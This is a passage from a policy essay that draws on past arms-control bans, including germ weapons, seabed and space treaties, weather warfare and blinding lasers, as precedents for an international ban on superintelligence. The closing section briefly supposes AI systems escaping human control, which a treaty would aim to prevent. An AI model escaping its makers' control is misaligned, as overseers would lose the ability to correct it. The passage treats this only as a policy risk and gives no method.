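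In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but they could not prove it from outside the country. Meselson, who had helped persuade the White House to give up germ weapons, thought for much of the 1980s that the Soviet explanation was plausible.

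Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. Meselson and his colleagues interviewed survivors and families, mapped where each victim had been during the day, and compared the map with weather records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in Science in 1994, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April, so the team concluded that the compound had released a cloud of spores that day.

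Proof came at least thirteen years after the leak, and only because the Soviet state had collapsed. The accident had given outsiders a clue they would not normally have, yet a leading expert still accepted the cover story. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, and in May 1992 he admitted that military work had caused it. Russia acknowledged the Soviet offensive programme that year, promised to end it, and agreed to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States. The visits petered out in the mid-1990s without Russia opening its main military laboratories.

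The United States says the violation continues. In 2005 the State Department charged that Moscow still had an offensive programme, the Arms Control Association reported. Twenty years later the department said the Russian programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, according to The Washington Times (2025). In May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to file its usual voluntary report that year as grounds for suspicion. A missing report is weak evidence, but no international body has the authority to inspect the sites and settle either country's charge.

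### Three decades of talks about inspection

Governments tried to fill this gap in the 1990s. After more than six years of negotiation, they had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and admit visitors from a new international organisation. The organisation could also have investigated suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The first objection had some merit, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The second shows that a state with legitimate secrets to protect can keep a ban and still resist inspection.

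Governments did not return to verification in earnest until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised its members by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the ban by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thinks AI will not solve verification, and reports that some experts now doubt anything can. He still urged diplomats to use the speech, because it signalled interest from a country that had resisted verification for decades.

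The proposal has had little substance so far. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no briefing paper followed. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned effective verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

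The working group did not finish its report that month, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed. The group decides by consensus, and Russia and Iran have raised most of the recent objections, according to CBW Events' daily reports from the talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August 2026 the United States also questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

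By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would set up another group to discuss possible verification measures rather than establish inspections, and even the agreed paragraphs will be lost if the whole report is not adopted. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

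### A lasting norm or a one-sided sacrifice

A defender of the convention can point out that no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping the weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful, despite violations, because they judge an agreement by how much it restrains states and do not expect perfect compliance.

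Lewis offers a simpler explanation for the restraint, which is that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and may infect the attacker. If he is right, most states would have avoided them without a treaty. The Soviet programme suggests that this is not the complete explanation, since one of the world's strongest militaries spent heavily on the weapons for two decades. Soviet leaders also went to great trouble to disguise the programme, which is some evidence of a norm against the weapons. Such secrecy makes it harder for an army to train with them.

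The United States destroyed its arsenal while the Soviet Union built a larger one, and critics can raise this as an objection. American compliance was also incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. More importantly, the Soviet advantage brought no known strategic gain, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

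The worse effect of having no inspections may have been that the Soviets did not believe the United States had disarmed, although it had. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. Restraint that nobody can confirm does little good in an agreement that depends on mutual trust.

The norm seems real, and it probably discouraged many states that might otherwise have started small programmes, but it did not stop a determined great power. That failure was tolerable because hidden stocks of anthrax do little harm unless somebody uses them or has an accident. If advocates of prohibition are right about the danger, a superintelligence ban that one major state secretly evaded for twenty years would have failed.

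### Whether a leading state could do without superintelligence

In the earlier two-state example, a government wanted either to match its rival or to build regardless. The United States in 1969 was in a third position. It did best by holding back even if the Soviet Union built biological weapons, so it could accept a treaty without inspectors. A superintelligence ban would be far easier to negotiate if a leading state saw its position the same way.

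The main obstacle is that superintelligence has no obvious substitute. Nuclear weapons could serve the military purposes for which American planners might have wanted germs, but they cannot speed up science or an economy. They might not even guarantee safety from a rival with superintelligence, if that rival found a way to disable them. Under a ban, a government could still get many benefits from weaker AI, though this would be less reassuring if it suspected that another country was secretly building something stronger.

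Meselson's argument about cheap weapons applies better to superintelligence. Few organisations can now afford to develop the most advanced AI. If the first superintelligence made later ones easy to copy or steal, a leading state could quickly lose its advantage and face many new threats, so it might prefer that nobody build the first one. But its leaders would have to give up a large expected gain now to avoid a danger that depends on how the technology spreads.

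Doubts about control could also make superintelligence look dispensable. But by 1969 American officials had more than two decades of their own research and field trials showing how hard biological weapons were to control, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

Neither leading power appears to have made such a judgement. Fluegel describes Trump as "fixated on AI dominance", and the American proposal for the germ weapons ban presents AI as the means of enforcing it. In Lewis's view, China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also warns that Chinese negotiators might use talks to slow the United States down.

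Even a convincing case for giving up a weapon may persuade only one side. Soviet leaders had much the same reasons as Nixon to give up biological weapons, since they also had a nuclear deterrent and their scientists knew how unpredictable germs were. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but still built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

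## Seabed, orbit and weather: banning what states had little wish to deploy

Several Cold War treaties barred weapons from places where, as far as anyone knows, no government had yet put them, whereas the United States gave up germ weapons only after building them. The Antarctic Treaty came first in 1959, followed by the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and the Seabed Treaty in 1971. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* groups them as agreements meant to keep conflict and nuclear weapons out of areas still free of them. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), opened for signature in 1977, extended the idea to a method of war, the deliberate alteration of weather and other natural processes.

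Nobody has proved a breach of the central ban in any of the four treaties, so they look like some of the most successful preemptive bans. But they may have succeeded only because hardly any government wanted to do what they prohibited.

### Antarctica, orbit and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Soldiers may support scientific work there, and the treaty does not affect states' rights on the high seas, so warships can still sail nearby. The superpowers gave up very little, because Antarctica is a long way from anything they planned to attack or defend. The more immediate danger was a quarrel over territory. Britain, Argentina and Chile had overlapping claims, and in 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British one. The treaty suspended the territorial claims without settling them.

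Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit, or ballistic missiles, which cross space on the way to their targets. Missiles were also the better weapon, because a bomb in orbit passes over a given target only at certain times and is hard to repair or hide. The Pentagon had said in 1962 that it had no programme to put such weapons in orbit, and both superpowers supported a UN resolution against them in 1963.

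The Soviet Union nevertheless developed a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sent a warhead into a low orbital path and brought it down before it completed an orbit. The warhead could approach the United States from the south and so avoid the radars that watched the Arctic. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty entered into force, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, disclosed the Soviet tests and said they did not break the treaty because the vehicle did not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles and retired them in the early 1980s. By then American satellites could detect launches directly, so an approach from the south was much less of a surprise.

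The Seabed Treaty bars nuclear weapons, and structures designed to store, test or launch them, from the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. Inside that limit, the ban does not apply to the coastal state. The superpowers first submitted rival drafts, which differed over what to prohibit and how to verify compliance, and agreed on a joint text in October 1969, according to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military equipment from the seabed, but the United States refused, partly because it used listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. The UN General Assembly approved the final draft in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*.

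The Seabed Treaty was easy for the superpowers to accept because both already had missile submarines at sea. The treaty covers weapons fixed to the seabed but not those on a vessel moving above it. Unlike a launcher on the ocean floor, a submarine can hide by moving and return to port for repairs.

### Making rain over Laos

States had more experience with altering the weather. Between March 1967 and July 1972, American aircraft based in Thailand dropped burning cartridges of silver and lead iodide into clouds, mostly over Laos. The iodide makes very cold water droplets freeze, which releases heat and pushes the cloud higher until rain falls. The Air Force hoped to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings on the Ho Chi Minh trail supply routes. The operation, best known as Popeye, involved 2,602 flights and cost about $3.6 million a year, according to a Pentagon briefing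 at a closed U.S. Senate hearing in March 1974.

The Pentagon had trouble showing that the operation worked, and the officer giving the briefing called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable". In a trial in October 1966, more than 85 per cent of the clouds tested reacted as hoped, and the Defense Intelligence Agency later estimated that seeding had raised rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. But there were too few ground stations to measure the effect. Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 enemy supply movements a week in early April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June. But the monsoon normally sets in during those months, and one of the two largest weekly drops in June came while a typhoon was bringing rain.

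Few officials had known about Popeye. Nobody had told the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose job included negotiating treaties, and the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia first learned of it from a newspaper column. Laird, the defence secretary who had asked for the review of germ weapons, told senators in April 1972 that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. In January 1974 he wrote to correct himself, saying that crews had done so in 1967 and 1968.

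Claiborne Pell, the senator who chaired the hearing, remarked that an elephant had laboured and a mouse had come forth. He worried less about rainmaking than about what might follow, such as hurricanes a military could steer or earthquakes it could set off. In 1972 he had proposed a treaty banning environmental warfare and all research directed at it. The Senate approved a slightly modified version of his resolution on 11 July 1973, according to *1978 ENMOD Convention on the Prohibition of Military and Other Hostile Use* (2016).

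The research clause drew an objection that is now also raised about AI. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified before Pell's subcommittee, said that nobody could separate militarily useful weather research from civilian research, since both studied clouds and how to seed them. In the Soviet Union, the military fired the shells and rockets used in civilian programmes to prevent hail. ENMOD eventually banned only hostile use and did not restrict research.

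### How the threshold got into the treaty

Most American government agencies came to favour some kind of ban. In *Action Memorandum*, a 1973 State Department paper, Pollack told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that physical constraints severely limited the military value of weather modification. The Defense Department still wanted to keep its options open.

By August 1974 officials had narrowed the choice to three policies: no limits, a ban on all hostile use, or a ban only on techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects. The last would leave the armed forces free to make rain or fog on a battlefield. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted the full ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits but could accept the partial ban, which they thought would do no serious damage to the military. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security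 Council Staff* warned that critics would say the partial ban outlawed everything "except the things we know how to do and have done". Guhin still recommended it as the starting point for talks, partly because other countries might be unable to detect small-scale use, though he thought the military case for rainmaking was "not very strong".

The U.S. State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that President Gerald Ford approved that approach. The Soviet Union had already proposed a broader ban at the United Nations, but in August 1975 the two governments submitted identical drafts that included the American threshold. Other countries, led by Mexico, objected that the threshold implied permission for anything below it. In December 1976 the General Assembly voted 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions, to send the convention to governments for signature, according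 to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*. It entered into force in October 1978.

Article I forbids hostile use of environmental modification techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and that cause destruction, damage or injury to another party. Any one of the three kinds of effect is enough. The negotiators also recorded how they understood each word, in a text reproduced by the United Nations:

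- Widespread means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting means continuing for months, or roughly a season.
- Severe means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Whether these definitions would have made Popeye illegal is debatable. The Pentagon told the Senate that the effects of seeding normally lasted about half an hour and never more than about six hours. Under ideal conditions, crews could join several clouds into a storm about 20 miles across, covering roughly 800 square kilometres, which is enough to count as widespread. Lawyers could also dispute whether to judge each flight separately or a whole season of flights together. The American negotiators wanted to keep this kind of rainmaking legal, but the wording they obtained does not clearly do so.

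### Peaceful use and geoengineering

Under Article III, the convention does not hinder peaceful environmental modification. This exception matters for solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The effects would easily be widespread and long-lasting, but a breach also requires a hostile purpose and harm to another party (ICRC, 2026). On the usual reading, a government that cooled its own farmland and weakened a neighbour's monsoon would not violate ENMOD unless it acted with hostile intent.

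Some lawyers want to apply the treaty more widely. *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) presents it as a possible limit on intentional environmental harm, both in and outside armed conflict. Even read broadly, though, the treaty bans only "military or any other hostile use", and hostile intent would be hard to prove against a government that said it was fighting climate change.

Taubenfeld had anticipated this gap. He doubted that anyone would use large-scale weather weapons and was more concerned that peaceful projects or industrial growth would change the climate. He feared that a ban on the weapons would make people think they had dealt with the whole danger. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might have the same worry about a treaty that covered only military AI.

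### Whether the bans prevented anything

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on taking war into new domains succeeded only where the ban drew a clear line and the weapons had little military value there. This makes it hard to tell how much the treaties contributed, since governments might have left the seabed and the weather alone anyway.

A defender of the treaties can reply that governments may race to build even weapons of low value, because they fear what a rival might be building. A 1974 Defense Department study of the military uses of weather modification cited the risk of technological surprise and included an annex on a "comprehensive Soviet program" (U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*). Each side could have spent heavily on a poor weapon just because the other was doing so. A treaty that requires little sacrifice can remove that fear, and Guhin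 listed this among the advantages of a ban.

Planning papers from before a ban can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much officials wanted the weapon. The ENMOD papers suggest that the treaty changed little. Guhin wrote that most of the destructive techniques it would ban would have limited military use, if any, even if someone managed to develop them.

What states did just outside a ban is better evidence of what they wanted, because the law was not holding them back. According to Air Force briefing slides reproduced in *1994 FOIAs Reveal Military Weather Modification Plans* (2013), ENMOD did not cover local, temporary changes such as extra rain, but the Air Force's official position since 1978 was that weather modification had little military payoff. The Seabed Treaty allows a state to put nuclear weapons on the seabed off its own coast, and no state is known to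 have done so. France never joined the treaty and is not known to have put any there either.

A treaty's effect would be clearest if a government wanted the weapon, could build it, and stopped because of the ban. No such case is known for the seabed or for large-scale weather weapons. The Soviet fractional-orbit missile comes closer because it stayed just within the legal limit, but Soviet engineers had begun work on it before the treaty existed, and it needed only part of an orbit to attack from the south. Antarctica gives the best reason to think a treaty prevented something, because armed men had confronted each other there before the treaty.

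### A possible nuclear weapon in orbit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may now be facing a harder test. In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed. American officials told reporters that the weapon involved a nuclear device and that Russia had not deployed it. Russia had said that a satellite it launched in 2022 was testing electronics in a high-radiation orbit, but in May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, said the radiation there was too low for the testing Russia described. Russia denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, and the United States did not publish proof.

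In April 2024 the United States and Japan put a resolution to the UN Security Council that reaffirmed Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said the text singled out one kind of weapon and the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. The clause on development would have gone further than the treaty, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not building them on the ground.

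If the American account is right, the value of the banned weapon has changed since 1967. Armed forces now depend on satellites, including commercial networks of thousands. A missile that destroys one satellite at a time would do little against such a network, but a nuclear explosion could disable many at once. An American nuclear test in 1962 damaged several satellites, although few were in orbit then. Such an explosion would also put the attacker's own satellites at risk. A rocket fired from the ground could carry the same bomb, as in the American test, but a device already in orbit would give less warning and could serve as a standing threat.

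### Another way to the same military end

Missiles and submarines let the superpowers do almost everything that weapons in orbit or on the seabed would have done, and bombs could block a road more reliably than cloud seeding could. A ban on superintelligence would leave governments with a less complete substitute. They could keep their nuclear weapons and weaker AI, but they would give up the larger gains they expect from superintelligence in science and industry.

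Even where weaker AI is a good enough substitute for superintelligence, improving it could bring a developer closer to building superintelligence. Submarines did not pose this problem, because building more of them brought a navy no closer to putting missiles on the ocean floor. The treaty would therefore have to set a capability threshold for an industry that already exists. A strict threshold would remove some of the substitutes that might persuade governments to accept the ban, but a loose one would let them come close to building superintelligence.

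## Blinding laser weapons: a narrow ban built on an existing revulsion

In 1995 blinding lasers were much closer to deployment than seabed nuclear launchers had ever been. A Chinese company was advertising one for export, and the US Army was about to buy another. By the end of the year, a conference that included the Chinese and US governments had banned the use of such weapons.

### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

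Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but the campaign that succeeded began in 1986. At an international Red Cross conference that year, Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution suggesting that laser attacks on people's eyes might already be illegal because they caused unnecessary suffering. A few governments with an interest in such weapons opposed it. Most others had never heard of the weapons and thought they were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an insider's account by an ICRC lawyer. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

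The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to learn whether the danger was real. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied what the beams would do to the retina. At the third meeting, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blinded than killed. The last meeting included 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity. The participants disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but most favoured a new protocol to the CCW. Many officials outside these meetings remained doubtful. They accepted that the law should protect civilians, but struggled with the idea that it should limit the injuries an army may inflict on enemy soldiers in battle.

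In 1993 France asked for the first review conference of the CCW, which governments wanted to use to strengthen the rules on landmines. Sweden kept pressing until they agreed that the conference could also consider new protocols, which gave the campaign against blinding lasers an opening. By January 1995, 25 countries had supported a laser protocol in the preparatory talks. Only the United States opposed one, but that could be enough to block it, because the conference was likely to require consensus.

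American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding a soldier was lawful, according to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that joined the effort in 1995. The United States had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some active and some dormant.

That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its leaflet said one of the main uses was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army, meanwhile, was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. The system's stated purpose was to jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

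These products ended up helping the campaign, because officials who had thought the weapon was decades away, if it ever came, could now read sales material for it. In July 1995, 51 members of Congress wrote to the American defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations to ban such use. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle-mounted system.

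The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, after only four half-day sessions. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, the conference failed to finish its work on landmines. The Acronym Institute reports that Hungary later became the twentieth state to ratify the protocol, which entered into force six months afterwards, on 30 July 1998.

The ICRC said that day that governments had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield for the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), is nearly true. Doswald-Beck mentions in a footnote that Britain had put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) reported the ICRC's claim that a flash from an Iraqi bunker had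 blinded an American soldier in 1991. The soldier was looking through a rangefinder at the time, and the flash could have come from a laser built for some other purpose.

### Borrowing the horror of gas

Campaigners against a weapon usually point to its victims, but blinding lasers had practically none, so the ICRC pointed to victims of gas instead. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

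The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique grafting. Campaigners link a new weapon to one that people already condemn, so that the condemnation carries over. The link is partly real and partly contrived, because the campaigners choose which resemblance to stress. Lasers have little in common with gas as weapons, since a laser can target one person and gas drifts over whoever is downwind. But the photograph showed the injury that lasers would cause, which made the comparison easy to accept.

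Campaigners also tied the ban to older law by invoking the rule against unnecessary suffering, which goes back to the declaration on explosive bullets. They argued that no state still blinded people as a punishment, although many still executed them. The European Parliament said that deliberate blinding went against the "dictates of the public conscience", a phrase from the Martens clause of the Hague Conventions. Under that clause, humane principles protect people even where no treaty covers their case.

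The comparison attached the stigma to one kind of injury, and the resulting ban makes little sense on any ordinary scale of harm. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that international law bans lasers designed to blind people but permits lasers that burn them to death. The same critic also argues in Just Security that the ban rests on outdated medicine, because doctors are getting better at treating blindness. This second objection is weaker, since the protocol covers only "irreversible and uncorrectable" loss of sight. If doctors learned to repair a retina after a laser strike, the injury would no longer meet the treaty's definition.

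### A weapon for the price of a rifle

A more self-interested argument persuaded armed forces. The ICRC told the Vienna conference that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle". It would also be light and easy to carry, so experts expected it to reach terrorists, criminals and repressive governments. In 1991 they estimated that rich countries could keep the weapon to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. After that, their own soldiers would be among the targets, and nobody had a good way to protect them.

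Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper for governments discussing autonomous weapons, credits this argument with helping to convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. A campaign group may overrate its side's arguments, but the Pentagon gave a similar reason when it announced the end of the rifle-mounted laser. Its spokesman said the United States hoped to stop the proliferation of "a new and dangerous weapon". Norinco's leaflet had also shown that the United States would not be the only seller.

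### What the protocol forbids, clause by clause

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other combat functions. It protects only "unenhanced vision". Much of this came from Perry's announcement, so the government that had resisted a protocol largely wrote its definition of the banned weapons.

The delegates argued over the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second use. The conference wrote the American meaning into the text at the ICRC's urging.

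"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation wanted the term so that armies could still use lasers against optical systems. Article 3 also allows this use, along with rangefinding and targeting, by excluding from the ban blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. It is less clear how this exclusion applies to binoculars, because a beam aimed at them passes through the lenses into the user's eyes, whereas a beam aimed at an electronic camera damages the camera. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call the injury to the user incidental. Her reading is sensible, though the text does not expressly settle the point.

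Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with their other military lasers, including by training their troops. An earlier draft would have prohibited anyone from using laser beams to blind as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers might face war crimes charges if a rangefinder blinded someone by accident, so they wanted the duty to fall on states. The German delegation objected that the conference should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals. Most delegations would have accepted the stricter rule but gave way to get agreement.

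Article 4 defines permanent blindness partly as visual acuity below 20/200, which means a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. A specialist in laser injuries told delegates that the acuity scale was unsuitable because it measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations insisted on a number anyway because they wanted a way to establish a violation. The conference kept the number and added a description in words.

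The protocol also forbids states from transferring the weapons to anyone. Austria pushed for this clause, warning that a party might otherwise supply them to a country outside the agreement.

The protocol does not expressly forbid developing, producing or storing blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four states objected that such a ban would need verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, and the chairman also thought it would require intrusive inspections. The conference also dropped Austria's proposal that parties consult one another about compliance, mostly for lack of time. A superintelligence prohibition would have to stop anyone from building the technology, but governments would not accept inspections to do that even for a weapon about the size of a rifle, in 1995, an unusually good year for arms control.

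The ban's narrow scope helped to win military consent. By 1995 armies depended on lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Sweden, the ban's most persistent supporter, assured other governments in 1994 that it did not want to restrict laser technology in general and that no modern military, including its own, would accept such a restriction. Japan and the European Union asked for the same assurance. The United States agreed to join a consensus as long as it could keep its lasers for targeting, rangefinding and attacking optical devices.

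The protocol's wording also allowed dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight. According to *Laser Dazzler Effects and Applications*, an American defence presentation, the protocol does not prohibit them because their makers intend the effect to be temporary and harmless, though each new device may need a legal review. Armies therefore kept every laser they relied on and had a milder substitute for the blinding weapons they gave up.

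### The record since 1995

By 2015, no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict and no party had violated the protocol, according to *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). Crootof calls the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon.

The most serious allegation since then came in 2018, when Ukraine's military said that at least six soldiers in the Donbas region had suffered serious eye damage since 2016 and that it suspected Russia was testing blinding lasers there. Later reports said that at least five of the injured had recovered almost all their sight. Nobody had identified the devices, and a permanent injury alone would not have proved a breach, because a rangefinder or a badly used dazzler can also destroy a retina. To prove a violation, an investigator would have to establish what the laser was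 designed to do, and would probably need to find the laser to do so.

Dazzlers blur the line between temporary and permanent blinding. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. American troops in Iraq used green dazzlers to get the attention of drivers approaching checkpoints and convoys, and officials credited the devices with saving civilians whom soldiers might otherwise have shot. But Groos reports in *Spike in Soldiers Injured by Lasers* that the lasers also appeared able to cause permanent damage, at least when soldiers misused them, and that some of the injured were American.

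A military registry for 2006 to 2018 contained few cases of laser exposure among American service members, and only a few of those involved lasting damage to sight, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Ocular Evaluation and Disposition after Suspected Laser Exposure* (2022). The registry covers only service members whose exposure was recorded in a medical record, so it cannot show how many drivers at checkpoints were hurt.

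Drollette (2014) concluded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that dazzlers were bringing the world closer to blinding weapons despite the protocol. However, some of the devices he describes measure the distance to a target and reduce their power when someone is close, which suggests that manufacturers were at least trying to stay within the law.

Lasers have spread among the public. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted more than 10,000 laser strikes on aircraft in 2025, nearly 48 per cent more than in 2020, according to *U.S. Air Force Developing Anti-Laser Eye Protection System* (2026). These strikes support the prediction that people would misuse such devices once they were cheap, though they do not breach a treaty about weapons of war.

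It is harder to judge how much of the military restraint is due to the ban. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser before the conference had adopted the protocol. It could have kept the weapon and argued that it was for use against optical equipment, which Article 3 allows. Doswald-Beck also saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its product. So the campaign seems to have changed behaviour in both countries, years before the protocol bound anyone. The evidence for an effect after that is weaker. Human Rights Watch claims only that stigma "may have contributed" to the lack of use, and armies with dazzlers had less reason to want anything stronger.

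### Whether the success can be repeated

Human Rights Watch wrote its 2015 paper to persuade governments to ban autonomous weapons in the same way. It argued that both campaigns faced critics who said that existing law was sufficient and that a ban would hold back useful technology. Yet after the 1995 ban, armies went on improving laser-guided weapons, and surgeons began routinely using lasers to correct eyesight. The ICRC still cites the protocol as proof that acting early works, as in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written ahead of the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

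Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, answered Human Rights Watch within weeks. She combined her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts, another legal scholar, to list twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include that the weapon is ineffective and unlikely to disrupt society or warfare, and that other means can achieve the same end. The ban itself should be clear and narrow, and outsiders should be able to identify violations. It also helps if similar weapons are already regulated and the public finds the weapon repellent.

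Blinding lasers had most of these features. Governments understood the weapons' effects well enough to know that they were giving up little. Crootof thinks only one of the twelve features, the involvement of campaign groups, favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

Her list deserves some caution. She and Watts drew it from the few bans in history, so one of the best-known successes would be expected to fit it. The features also overlap, and lasers did not have all of them. For instance, lasers are not inherently indiscriminate, which Doswald-Beck says made the campaign harder. But the central point, that states gave up something marginal, does not depend on exactly how many of the features lasers had.

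Human Rights Watch anticipates this objection in its paper. The group concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons might revolutionise it, but argues that this makes a ban more urgent, because a more powerful weapon could start an arms race and do far more harm. Crootof replies that the group never considers how the difference affects governments' willingness to give the weapon up.

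How urgently a ban is needed and how feasible it is are separate matters. A weapon can be so powerful that the world badly needs a ban and no capable state will accept one. The danger makes a ban more feasible only when it also threatens the weapon's owner. Western armies became more willing to ban blinding lasers once they pictured their own soldiers as the victims. Whether governments become more willing to ban superintelligence for the same reason depends on how likely they think they are to lose control of it.

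The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, raises a difficulty in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM) that Human Rights Watch had treated more lightly. He writes that blinding lasers were relatively easy to define and their use is easy to prove afterwards, whereas autonomy is "a feature set" that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes with a few lines of code. The Ukrainian case suggests that the use of lasers is harder to prove than Wallach allows, but his point about definition stands. A blinding laser is a separate object that a government can decline to buy without changing anything else it owns.

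### Cutting superintelligence out of AI

The negotiators in 1995 could ban blinding lasers without banning other military lasers, such as rangefinders, because no other use required permanently blinding people. A ban on superintelligence would remove developers' main product along with the hazard, because the dangerous capability, outperforming people at every cognitive task, is also the one they are trying to sell.

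Drafters could copy the protocol more closely and forbid only systems specifically designed to escape human control. Most governments could easily sign that, since hardly anyone wants to build such a system. But, like the purpose test in the germ weapons treaty, it would not cover a system that escaped against its makers' intentions. Article 3 of the laser protocol excuses unintended harm so that armies can keep using their laser equipment. In a superintelligence treaty, the same exception would excuse an accidental loss of control, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

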